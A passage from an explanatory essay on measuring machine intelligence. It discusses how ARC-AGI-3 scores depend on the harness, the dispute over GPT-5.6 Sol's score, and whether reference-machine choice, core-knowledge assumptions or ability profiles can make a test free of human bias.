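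The instructions now tell the model to "include any context you want to carry forward" in its reply. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation changed the wording when it tested Opus 4.8, and did not retest six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. A note disappears along with the turn that contains it, so the model has to keep copying it into later replies. Astra's notes were very compact. In one game, it wrote part of a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms.

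The Provider Adapter harness uses features that each model's provider designed for long conversations. It sends the model's private reasoning back with every request, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets too long, the model writes a summary that replaces the older turns. Providers call this compaction. The Provider Adapter does not prompt the model to take notes.

### GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses

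ARC Prize ran Astra on the 55 games it reserves for commercial models, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
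| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning generally helped, but it could not make up for the lost context. Astra scored far higher with the Provider Adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. With the Standard harness, it scored lower at low effort than at none, perhaps because a model that does no private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. Under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, each score comes from a single run, so the small differences between the Provider Adapter scores mean little.

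The Provider Adapter raised the score by more than 61 points even with reasoning effort set to none (bottom row), when there was presumably little or no private reasoning to preserve. Most of that gain therefore probably came from how the adapter handles long histories.

Keeping context also cost less. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort level, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens, the small units of text that providers charge for. This was partly because the model did not have to work out the game again before every move. Providers also charge less for text that repeats the start of the previous request, and dropping the oldest turns changes that start. In a simpler experiment, Lencevicius found that a harness that dropped old turns used fewer tokens than one that kept everything, but cost three to four times as much.

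With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. On late levels, only the more successful players count towards that baseline. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models that could solve the games to still need many more actions than people.

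Later models have reached similar scores. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 96.37% and Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%, along with the November models from the previous section at 97% to 100%. Smaller or cheaper models vary widely, from 72.44% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 2.82% for Claude Haiku 5.5. ARC Prize does not list the harness used for each score, so some comparisons are misleading. GPT-5.6 is listed at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%, but GPT-5.6 was tested with the older set-up and GPT-6 almost certainly with the Provider Adapter. With the minimal harness for both, the score would still have risen from about 8% to 63% in under two months.

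### Summaries, notes and private reasoning

The two official harnesses differ in several ways at once, so Lencevicius changed them one at a time. He ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games, with these scores in per cent:

| Harness | ft09 | sb26 | r11l | cd82 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: drops old turns, invites notes | 18.1 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Summarises old turns, invites notes | 100 | 100 | 11.2 | 41.1 | 63.1 |
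| Summarises old turns, no invitation | 18.1 | 100 | 14.3 | 13.0 | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter: also returns private reasoning | 100 | 100 | 14.3 | 73.0 | 71.8 |

Replacing the deleted turns with a summary closed most of the gap, even though the harness still discarded the private reasoning. Removing the one sentence that invites notes then lowered the score by 27 points, and restoring the reasoning raised it by more than that. Notes and retained reasoning may therefore serve much the same purpose. Lencevicius did not test a harness that had both.

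These figures are tentative because each comes from one run, and he picked games on which the official harnesses had already produced very different scores. On ft09, an earlier run with the Standard harness scored 58.2% instead of 18.1%. An earlier run with summaries and no invitation scored 71.4%, and counting it would cut the apparent contribution of the private reasoning from 57% of the gap to 35%. The experiment is good evidence that summaries matter a great deal for this model on these games, but it does not establish how much the private reasoning matters.

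Lencevicius's simpler experiment had many more trials and a clearer result. A model saw a fact, played some routine steps, and then had to choose the fact from ten options. With the full history, the small model GPT-6 Luna was right every time. When the harness dropped old turns, Luna was right in all 200 trials if it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 of 200 if it couldn't, about what guessing would give. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed the same pattern, except that it did not guess when it couldn't look the fact up, so it got none of those trials right.

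Inviting Luna to take notes raised its success rate to only 28.5% on facts it couldn't look up. It always answered correctly when it had written the fact down, but it had done so in only 21.5% of the trials. Recording the right fact is hard because the model has to choose what to write before it is clear which facts will matter.

In ARC-AGI-3 the same problem should get worse as a game goes on, since later levels build on earlier ones. ARC Prize's published runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash fit this. With the Standard harness, the model cleared 83% of the first and second levels it reached but only 58% of those from the fourth onwards. With the Provider Adapter, it cleared 94% and 84%. Lencevicius warns that these rates mostly reflect where each run stopped, because the only level a run can fail is the last one it reaches. Still, the late levels carry most of the points, so getting stuck there lowers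 the score considerably.

### The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol

ARC Prize began reporting Provider Adapter results after a public disagreement with OpenAI. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test, and later that month Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2%. OpenAI found Sol's score puzzling because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI looked at its attempts and blamed the harness. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, while producing about a sixth as much text. They did not report separate scores for retained reasoning and compaction.

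The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. But Sol's score is for the public games and Opus 5's is for the private ones, so the scores can't show which model was better.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize answered that its official scores use a standard set-up without provider-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair. François Chollet, by contrast, accepted general settings that any customer could switch on, but ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He admitted that using different settings for different providers created "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

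There are good arguments for giving every model the same minimal interface. A difference in scores then can't come from one provider having better conversation software. Anyone can also read exactly what the model carried from move to move, whereas outsiders can't inspect the private reasoning that the Provider Adapter returns. ARC Prize also notes that the Standard harness provides everything a player needs to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to preserve. Deciding what is worth remembering is arguably part of intelligence, and ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to do it. Astra has already scored 62.7% with the Standard harness.

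OpenAI also has a strong case. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and its products keep that reasoning available. A harness that removes it tests the models in a condition that ordinary users never encounter. The same interface also doesn't suit every model equally, since it favours those that happen to write good notes. The Decoder adds that the API that ARC Prize used for OpenAI's models may have lacked features that Anthropic's already offered, in which case the set-up was not uniform.

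A minimal harness may therefore rank models incorrectly, which would undermine the main reason for having one. *When Agents Fail* (2026), which covers other benchmarks, reports that changing the harness can reverse the order of two models. The effect isn't always large. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), scores differed by 16.8 percentage points across 12 models with the same harness, but by only 5 to 7 points across harnesses with the same model. ARC-AGI-3 seems unusually sensitive to the harness because a player has to learn the rules from its own earlier moves.

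The Standard harness is a reasonable way to test which models can manage their own notes, but the Provider Adapter is fairer for comparing models with people, because the people who set the baseline could remember what they had been thinking. Since September, ARC Prize's policy has been to report the two kinds of result separately.

### Does a harness hide or add information?

Returning a model's private reasoning to it is fair under Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's rule. The reasoning comes from grids the model has already seen and from what it knew before the game, so it contains no new evidence about the game's rules. The same is true of a summary the model writes itself.

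Early in a game, while the record still contains every grid and every move, discarding the model's reasoning loses no information in Shannon's sense. The model could in principle reach all its old conclusions again, but it has to repeat the work before each move and may not reach the same conclusion twice. This is a milder version of the problem with the encrypted screen.

After about 40 grids, the harness also starts deleting observations, which does hide information. A player can sometimes repeat an old move to see its effect again, but the repeat counts as an action. A player who would otherwise have matched a baseline of 10 actions scores only 51% on the level after four repeats.

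A person's screen, however, doesn't show old grids, so people rely on their own memory. If the harness were only a display, the Standard harness would be generous, since it lets a model reread dozens of earlier grids. In the 2011 experiment, Q-learning also kept its table from move to move within an exercise. Deleting a model's reasoning after each move seems more like wiping part of the subject's memory during the test than changing the display.

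A defender of the Standard harness could reply that a language model has no such memory to wipe. Its parameters don't change during a game, and its reasoning is just text it has produced. On this view, the provider's software adds a memory that the model lacks, and the Standard harness leaves that addition out. The fairness rule can't resolve this because it applies only after someone has decided whether the test subject is the model alone or the model with the provider's software.

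### Harnesses built around the games

ARC Prize originally planned to keep all harnesses off its official leaderboard, except the simple program that passes grids and actions back and forth, because it worried that a score might reflect the designer's intelligence instead of the model's. As an extreme case, it released a "harness" that replays human solutions and, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, scores 100% on all the public games. A less obvious case is a harness with strategies written for this kind of game.

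The technical report supports the policy with a trial. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and tested the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87. On bp35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that a specially engineered harness does not carry over from games its designers have seen to ones they haven't.

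The example doesn't support that conclusion very well. Neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the researchers worked with, so the 97.1% was a success on an unseen game. And bp35 is hard for people too. But the harness helped enormously with one game and not at all with another, which is a good reason not to judge a harness by a few games.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later harness of the same name from Duke, which contains very little that is specific to the benchmark. It builds on commercial coding agents, which let a model read files and write and run programs. The harness adds a log of every action, its result and the complete grid. The model sees only a small part of this log at a time, but it can search the rest with code. The same method also worked on NetHack, a long dungeon game.

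On the public games, with up to 500 actions each, GPT-5.5 averaged 24.0% as a plain coding agent and 41.2% with the log. Most of the benefit depended on being able to run programs. The model scored 23.1% when it could only read the log, 27.2% with text search added, and 38.3% with Python added. In the maze game m0r0, it wrote its own simulation and used it to find routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log.

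ARC Prize also tested Astra with PRO-LONG. In tu93, a maze with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find its way, handle combat, predict the guards' patrols and check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize notes that the people it tested could not run code and had no scratch pad. It treats results like Astra's as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

Other general-purpose harnesses have had mixed results. In *Continual Harness*, Karten (2026) describes one that he and his colleagues first built for Pokémon. It lets the model edit its own instructions and save useful routines. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it scored 20.54% on the public games, compared with 8.25% for Hermes, another general harness. Hermes completed more levels (70 to 64), but on those levels it averaged 15.3 times the human baseline number of actions, compared with 1.48 times for Continual Harness on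 the levels it completed. Hermes also had a looser limit on actions, so it could finish levels that Continual Harness had to abandon.

Two of the top three entries in the first round of the open-source competition did better with less hand-written help. The competition runs smaller models without internet access. The Duck, by Tufa Labs, won the first Milestone Prize, which ARC Prize awarded in June 2026. It lets a model with 27 billion parameters study each game by writing Python and view the grid as an image or as text. Tufa Labs found that its hand-designed tools made the model worse, and that the model did better when it improvised. Third place went to a system called forge, whose best run had all its extra machinery switched off. According to Lencevicius, all three winners of the second Milestone Prize built on The Duck.

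Reki, which came second, includes a fallback that gives priority to clicking on small shapes in rare colours, because these are likely to be buttons. The fairness rule can apply to this fallback because it contains information about the games that came from the designer. But a person who sees a small bright square will probably have the same idea, so removing the fallback would not make the comparison between the model and the person equal either.

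### Where the subject ends

If a person with pen and paper is a different test subject from the person alone, then a model with Python is a different subject from the model without it, and a high PRO-LONG score is weak evidence of how well the model would do unaided. The score is still useful to people who use coding agents, since they will want to know what the model and Python can do together.

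The boundary is harder to draw for software that the provider supplies. ARC Prize switches tools off by default, but the technical report says that a model might still use its own tools behind the provider's interface, where outsiders can't check. The report also predicts that good ideas will move from independent harnesses into commercial models, as step-by-step reasoning did when it went from a way of prompting GPT-3 to a part of OpenAI's o1. If the provider's interface marks the boundary, a program that counts as an aid could later count as part of the subject because a provider has built it in.

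Chollet's criterion is better because it is based on what the software was made for. Retained reasoning and compaction pass because a model can use them on any long task. Standard coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex also pass, since nobody built them for ARC-AGI-3 and anyone can pay to use them. An examiner can use the criterion to exclude software that reveals how the games work, but not to decide whether a model with a programming tool should be compared with a person without one.

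To compare people with models, the examiner has to match the conditions on both sides. A person without paper is best compared with a model that keeps its reasoning but can't run code. If the model can write programs, people should at least have paper and a record of their earlier moves, and ideally a computer. ARC Prize's baseline comes only from people without any of these, so nobody knows how many actions people would save with them.

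An examiner could also put people in something like the position of a model in the Standard harness. A different person would make each move, working out the game from the recent grids and any notes left by previous players, then deciding what to pass on to the next. If the players finished most games in about the usual number of actions, the Standard harness would seem to be a reasonable test of a skill that people have. If they kept getting stuck on the later levels, Astra's 62.7% might be better than most people could do under the same conditions.

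## Can a test be free of human assumptions?

Even if ARC Prize gave people and models identical conditions, people would still have written the games and chosen which to keep. The anYnt team wanted tasks that did not depend on such choices.

Legg and Hutter make the strongest case that a test can be free of human assumptions. In *Universal Intelligence* they argue that ordinary intelligence tests reflect the culture and values of the people who choose the questions, whereas computation does not depend on culture or species. All general models of computation proposed so far can compute the same functions, so a mathematician from another planet should arrive at the same set of computable environments. The test can then grade those environments by program length, without measuring how any group of subjects performs. Everything specific to a subject's senses and body is part of the interface,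 which seems to leave nothing human in the task.

Legg and Hutter did not assume that people would do well. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, so they wondered whether some learning algorithms might score higher than a person. If so, the 2011 tie between people and Q-learning could have been a genuine result.

The trouble is that a program has a length only in some particular language, and somebody has to choose the language.

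### Two languages, two rankings

A test could include one environment where the subject has to find its way through a maze on a grid, and another where it has to press a button only when an odd number of lights are on.

Now take two toy languages. Map has a built-in command for moving around a grid, and Count has one for telling odd numbers from even ones. Each language can do everything the other can, but a programmer has to spell out the missing command, which takes five extra bits. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, each extra bit halves an environment's weight:

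| | Length in Map | Weight in Map | Length in Count | Weight in Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 3 bits | 1/8 | 8 bits | 1/256 |
| Lights | 8 bits | 1/256 | 3 bits | 1/8 |

Suppose one subject, the navigator, averages 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 with the lights. Another, the counter, averages 0.2 in the maze and 0.9 with the lights. They do equally well everywhere else. With Map as the reference machine, these two environments contribute

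$$\text{navigator: } \frac{0.9}{8} + \frac{0.2}{256} \approx 0.113 \qquad \text{counter: } \frac{0.2}{8} + \frac{0.9}{256} \approx 0.029$$

With Count, the two totals swap, so the other subject is now the more intelligent one, even though the subjects and environments are the same as before.

People resemble the navigator, which is partly why the anYnt team avoided grids. A reference machine with grid movement built in would restore the human advantage, even though choosing that machine looks like a purely technical decision. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the same effect in real programming languages. A machine like Lisp, which is built around lists, would give more weight to environments that lists describe compactly, while one like Prolog would favour environments with logical rules.

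The usual defence is that program lengths on any two universal machines differ by at most a constant, which is five bits here:

$$|K_{\text{Map}}(\mu) - K_{\text{Count}}(\mu)| \le 5$$

But Legg and Hutter's formula puts most of its weight on environments with very short programs, where a five-bit difference in program length can change a weight by a factor of 32. A constant of 20 bits would allow a factor of about a million. A short test that draws a few environments from this distribution has the same skew, and a longer test would only estimate the skewed average more precisely.

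### Rigging the reference machine

The definition of a universal machine does not limit this effect. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) shows how to give any chosen environment a weight of 1/2. The one-digit program "1" runs that environment, and every ordinary program must begin with eleven zeros. The machine is still universal because it can run everything, but all the other environments together have a weight of at most 1/2,048. A subject's universal intelligence is then almost exactly half its score in the chosen environment.

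Leike and Hutter (2015) went further in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, although Hutter had helped devise the measure. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but by definition no agent can beat it on Legg and Hutter's measure, provided that AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine.

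To make AIXI fail, they change the measure's machine and leave AIXI as it was:

1. Find the first action that AIXI takes.
2. Define an environment in which that action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever.
3. Choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight.

AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also prove that any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, scores very close to the maximum on some reference machine. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

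This can happen even when the constant between machines is small. The rigged machine needs about ten extra bits to run any ordinary program, since 2⁻¹⁰ is about 0.001. The special environment is also easy to describe, because it depends only on the first action.

The constant is much more useful for pure prediction. Someone who predicts a sequence with poor starting assumptions makes a limited number of extra mistakes, because they see the correct answer after every prediction. But when someone has to act, they see only the results of the actions they take, and may never try the one that would have proved their assumptions wrong.

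### Can a better choice of machine help?

No examiner would choose the machines in Leike and Hutter's proofs, which they call unnatural. The proofs show that using a universal machine is not enough to make a measure objective, but not that every sensible choice of machine would give a different ranking.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change the ranking of subjects. They suggested using only simple machines, and expected the choice among these to matter little for highly intelligent subjects. They also found that natural choices of machine hardly affected the order of the simple agents they considered. This is plausible for those agents, because each was a more capable version of the last. If one subject does at least as well as another in every environment, it scores at least as high under any weights. But a person and a dolphin, or a person and a program,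 are each likely to do better in some environments, so their ranking depends on the weights.

Others have looked for a machine that is natural in a mathematical sense. According to Leike and Hutter, Markus Müller tried to find one by considering how easily universal machines simulate each other, but the stable distribution he was looking for does not exist. One could instead accept only machines with a short translation to and from an agreed standard, but somebody would still have to choose the standard.

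Practice is a more promising answer. Legg and Veness note that a very powerful agent should do well on any reference machine if it can first train on sample environments. AIXI, for example, could learn from practice that its usual first move leads to disaster. But slower learners would need more practice, and the examiner would have to decide how much to give.

For their own test, Legg and Veness used BF, a language with only eight commands, and generated environments from random strings of its symbols. They expected such a simple machine to produce abstract problems, like the number series in IQ tests. A more complex machine could have three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, which would make the test more like the real world but much harder to develop.

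A test has to favour some environments to tell subjects apart, even though weighting them all equally might seem fairer. Infinitely many environments can't be weighted equally, but Hibbard tried it with a finite set of environments that never return to an earlier state, and proved that every subject then gets the same score. For each environment that gives a reward of 1 at some point, an otherwise identical one gives 0, so a genius and a random player both average 0.5. This is a version of the no-free-lunch theorem, which says that no method beats another when averaged over all possible problems.

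Lattimore and Hutter (2011) reply in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that a preference for compressible problems (those with some regular structure) is enough for an algorithm to succeed in every interesting field. That is a good reason to prefer regular environments to noise, but it gives no reason to choose between the maze and the lights, since both are regular.

Hibbard's own solution was to write environments in an ordinary programming language with numbers, so that they would resemble the physical world. Assuming a physical world is not specific to humans, since dolphins and robots live in it too. But the designers still have to choose which features to include, and they are likely to think first of the ones people use.

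### Chollet's case for a human-centred test

If a test must favour some tasks, its designers can at least be open about which ones. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) rejects both universal psychometrics and Legg and Hutter's measure, and writes, "An anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary."

He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so we can speak of general fitness, but it would not help anyone on the surface of Venus. Human thinking is general in the same limited way. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They can pack shapes together in two dimensions, find it harder in three, and effectively cannot do it in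 four.

Chollet concludes that a measure of intelligence only makes sense for a stated range of tasks, and that human-relevant tasks are the only range researchers can meaningfully assess at present. The first claim is sound, but the second does not follow from it, because the no-free-lunch theorem is equally compatible with a range of tasks that matter to dolphins. The second claim still has a strong practical basis, since human designers would find it hard to tell whether they had written a good test for dolphins.

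His other main argument is that skill alone is not intelligence. A developer can "buy" skill at any one task by building in the solution or supplying unlimited training data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a subject turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. Leaving out an average over different courses of training, his formula is

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \cdot \frac{GD_T}{P_T + E_T}\right]$$

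For each task *T*, ω is the value the examiner places on it and θ is the level of skill the subject reaches. *GD* is the generalisation difficulty, meaning how far a good solution goes beyond what worked in training. *P* is how much of the solution the subject already had at the start, and *E* is how much relevant new information it received in training.

Suppose two subjects reach the same skill on the same task, with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 and prior knowledge of 0.2 for both. If the first needs experience of 0.3 and the second needs 0.8, the fraction is 0.6/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1.2 for the first and 0.6/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.6 for the second, so the first subject learned twice as efficiently.

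Chollet's formula has the same problem, because it measures *GD*, *P* and *E* by program length on a fixed universal machine, and the results depend on the choice of machine. He acknowledges that the task values are subjective and that his ARC puzzles come with no measure of how much generalisation each one requires.

The formula is more useful as a source of rules for a fair comparison. The subjects should start with similar knowledge, be able to learn the same tasks, and reach the same level of skill. The test should list all the knowledge it assumes, and its tasks should be new to the subjects and their developers. Under these rules, the subject that needs less experience is more intelligent.

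Chollet writes that systems with more prior knowledge than the test assumes should not take it. A language model trained on much of the internet, including ARC puzzles, has far more. Adults also know a great deal that they weren't born with. The designers can only try to write tasks in which the extra knowledge doesn't help.

### What core knowledge leaves in and out

The knowledge that ARC assumes comes from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. The theory proposes that people are born with four kinds of assumption: that the world contains lasting, solid objects; that some of these are agents with goals; that small quantities can be compared and added; and that space has distances, directions, insides and outsides. *ARC-AGI-3* lists objects, agents, geometry and simple physics, such as gravity and bouncing, as the knowledge it assumes. It rules out letters, digits, pictures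 of things like keys, and conventions such as green for "go".

These rules remove much of what depends on culture, as the anYnt team did by rejecting the skull. What remains may not be especially human. Chollet believes that core knowledge evolved very long ago and that people share most of it with many animals, especially other primates. An ape with a suitable interface might therefore meet the test's assumptions better than some computer programs do.

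The assumptions can still lower a subject's score. In a game where a blue block slides behind a wall and comes out on the other side, a person would see one block throughout. A subject without the idea that objects persist would see some blue cells vanish and others appear, and would have to use actions to find out that they belong to the same object. It would score lower than the person even if it learned just as fast from what it saw. Chollet accepts that systems with less prior knowledge are at a disadvantage. He also concedes that psychologists do not know exactly what people are born with, and that ARC may not capture it correctly.

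Designers also introduce a human influence when they select puzzles by whether people can solve them. Chollet kept an original ARC puzzle only if at least one of three people with high IQs had solved it, and ARC Prize requires two out of ten people to finish each game. Suppose a person and a machine can each solve half of 400 candidate games, independently of each other, and the designers keep the 200 that the person can solve. The person now scores 100% and the machine 50%, although both would have scored 50% on the full set. ARC Prize's rule is looser, since most people fail some of the games it keeps, but it still raises people's scores relative to machines'.

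The rule also excludes problems that no person can solve, such as puzzles in four dimensions or ones that require holding hundreds of facts in mind, so a machine gets no credit for being good at these. *ARC-AGI-3* describes its target as the remaining gap between AI and people, and says new versions of the test are needed as that gap changes. A test of this kind can't measure a machine that is ahead of people, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo had objected to Detterman's plan for that reason.

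### From one score to a profile of abilities

Hernández-Orallo has moved away from a single universal score. His earlier survey, *AI Evaluation*, said that tests become harder to build when they have to test a wider range of subjects, and argued for measuring abilities instead of performance on particular tasks. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls the search for a universal psychometrics "a colossally difficult endeavour", and warns that experiments from cognitive science will fail if researchers apply them to AI with only simple changes.

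*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which he wrote with Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, proposes 18 separate scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how much material it contains. For instance, ten easy sums are harder to get completely right than one, but they need no more mathematical ability.

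For each scale, a written guide describes levels from 0 to "5 or above". A question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved may be level 4 for understanding minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model used the guides to grade 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. The team then gave the questions to 15 language models and estimated each model's level on each scale from how its success changed as the questions became more demanding on that scale.

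In the team's simplified example, a system has four abilities at levels (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The system will probably fail because its second ability is too low. A system at (1, 5, 2, 0) would probably succeed despite having a lower average, and a single score would not show this. A profile also avoids the dispute over Map and Count, because it would report the navigator's and the counter's results separately and nobody would have to decide how to weight mazes against lights.

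The paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, the profiles help explain why researchers have disagreed about whether AI can reason, since the tests they used required very different levels of the same abilities.

Zhou and colleagues don't claim to have removed human assumptions. They took most of the abilities they measure from research on people and animals, and wanted scales that people could understand. They left out hearing, which did not apply to language models, and described working memory and processing speed as not very informative about AI. A bat's ability to find its way by echoes would have no scale of its own. The *ADELE technical blog*, which discusses the *Nature* paper, suggests that the same basic abilities may appear in humans, animals and machines, but the paper's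 15 subjects were all language models, so the study did not test this.

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Tidler, Téhénan and colleagues (2026) later tie the scales more closely to people. They want each level to correspond to the share of the world's population that would succeed. With a base of 10, for example, a tenth as many people would succeed at each level as at the one below. Since nobody has tested the whole world, they use results from several large studies and ask language models to estimate how the results would differ in other populations. These estimates may be least reliable for people about whom little has been written.

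*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a narrower standard, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The same machine could therefore be above the human level by one standard and below it by the other.

A profile can also show how much a system's apparent ability depends on the choice of test. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for several AI systems, including two Gemini 3 models. The systems had similar profiles, and were strongest in areas such as factual memory and language and weakest in areas such as planning and object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. They would have looked more capable on a language test than on a test built on core knowledge such as object permanence.

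### Tasks, scales and low scores

Each approach leaves some decisions to people:

| | Legg and Hutter's measure | Chollet's human-centred test | Ability profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tasks? | whoever picks the reference machine | designers, who keep what people can solve | researchers who choose the abilities and collect the questions |
| Who sets the scale? | the same person, through program length | the people who take the test first | the authors of the guides, or a human population |
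| What does a dolphin's low score mean? | it does badly where that machine's programs are short | it learns human-style tasks less efficiently than people do | it falls short on particular abilities that people have named |

The first row involves a trade-off. Chollet mostly avoided generating his puzzles with a program, because a developer who worked out the generator could solve every puzzle at once. Sanghi and Dowe's program had exploited a similar weakness in letter series. Puzzles written by hand are more varied, but they contain more of their writers' habits of thought.

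The last row assumes that the dolphin had a good interface, and even then none of the three low scores would show that it was unintelligent in general. An examiner could learn more by varying the human choice in each case. With Legg and Hutter's measure, the examiner could repeat the calculation with several simple reference machines to see whether the dolphin stays behind. With a human-centred test, the examiner could build a second test from tasks that at least two out of ten dolphins can solve, then give both tests to both species. If each species scored higher on its own test, the dolphin's low score would mostly reflect who had selected the tasks. If people scored higher on both, it would be much harder to attribute the low score to that selection.
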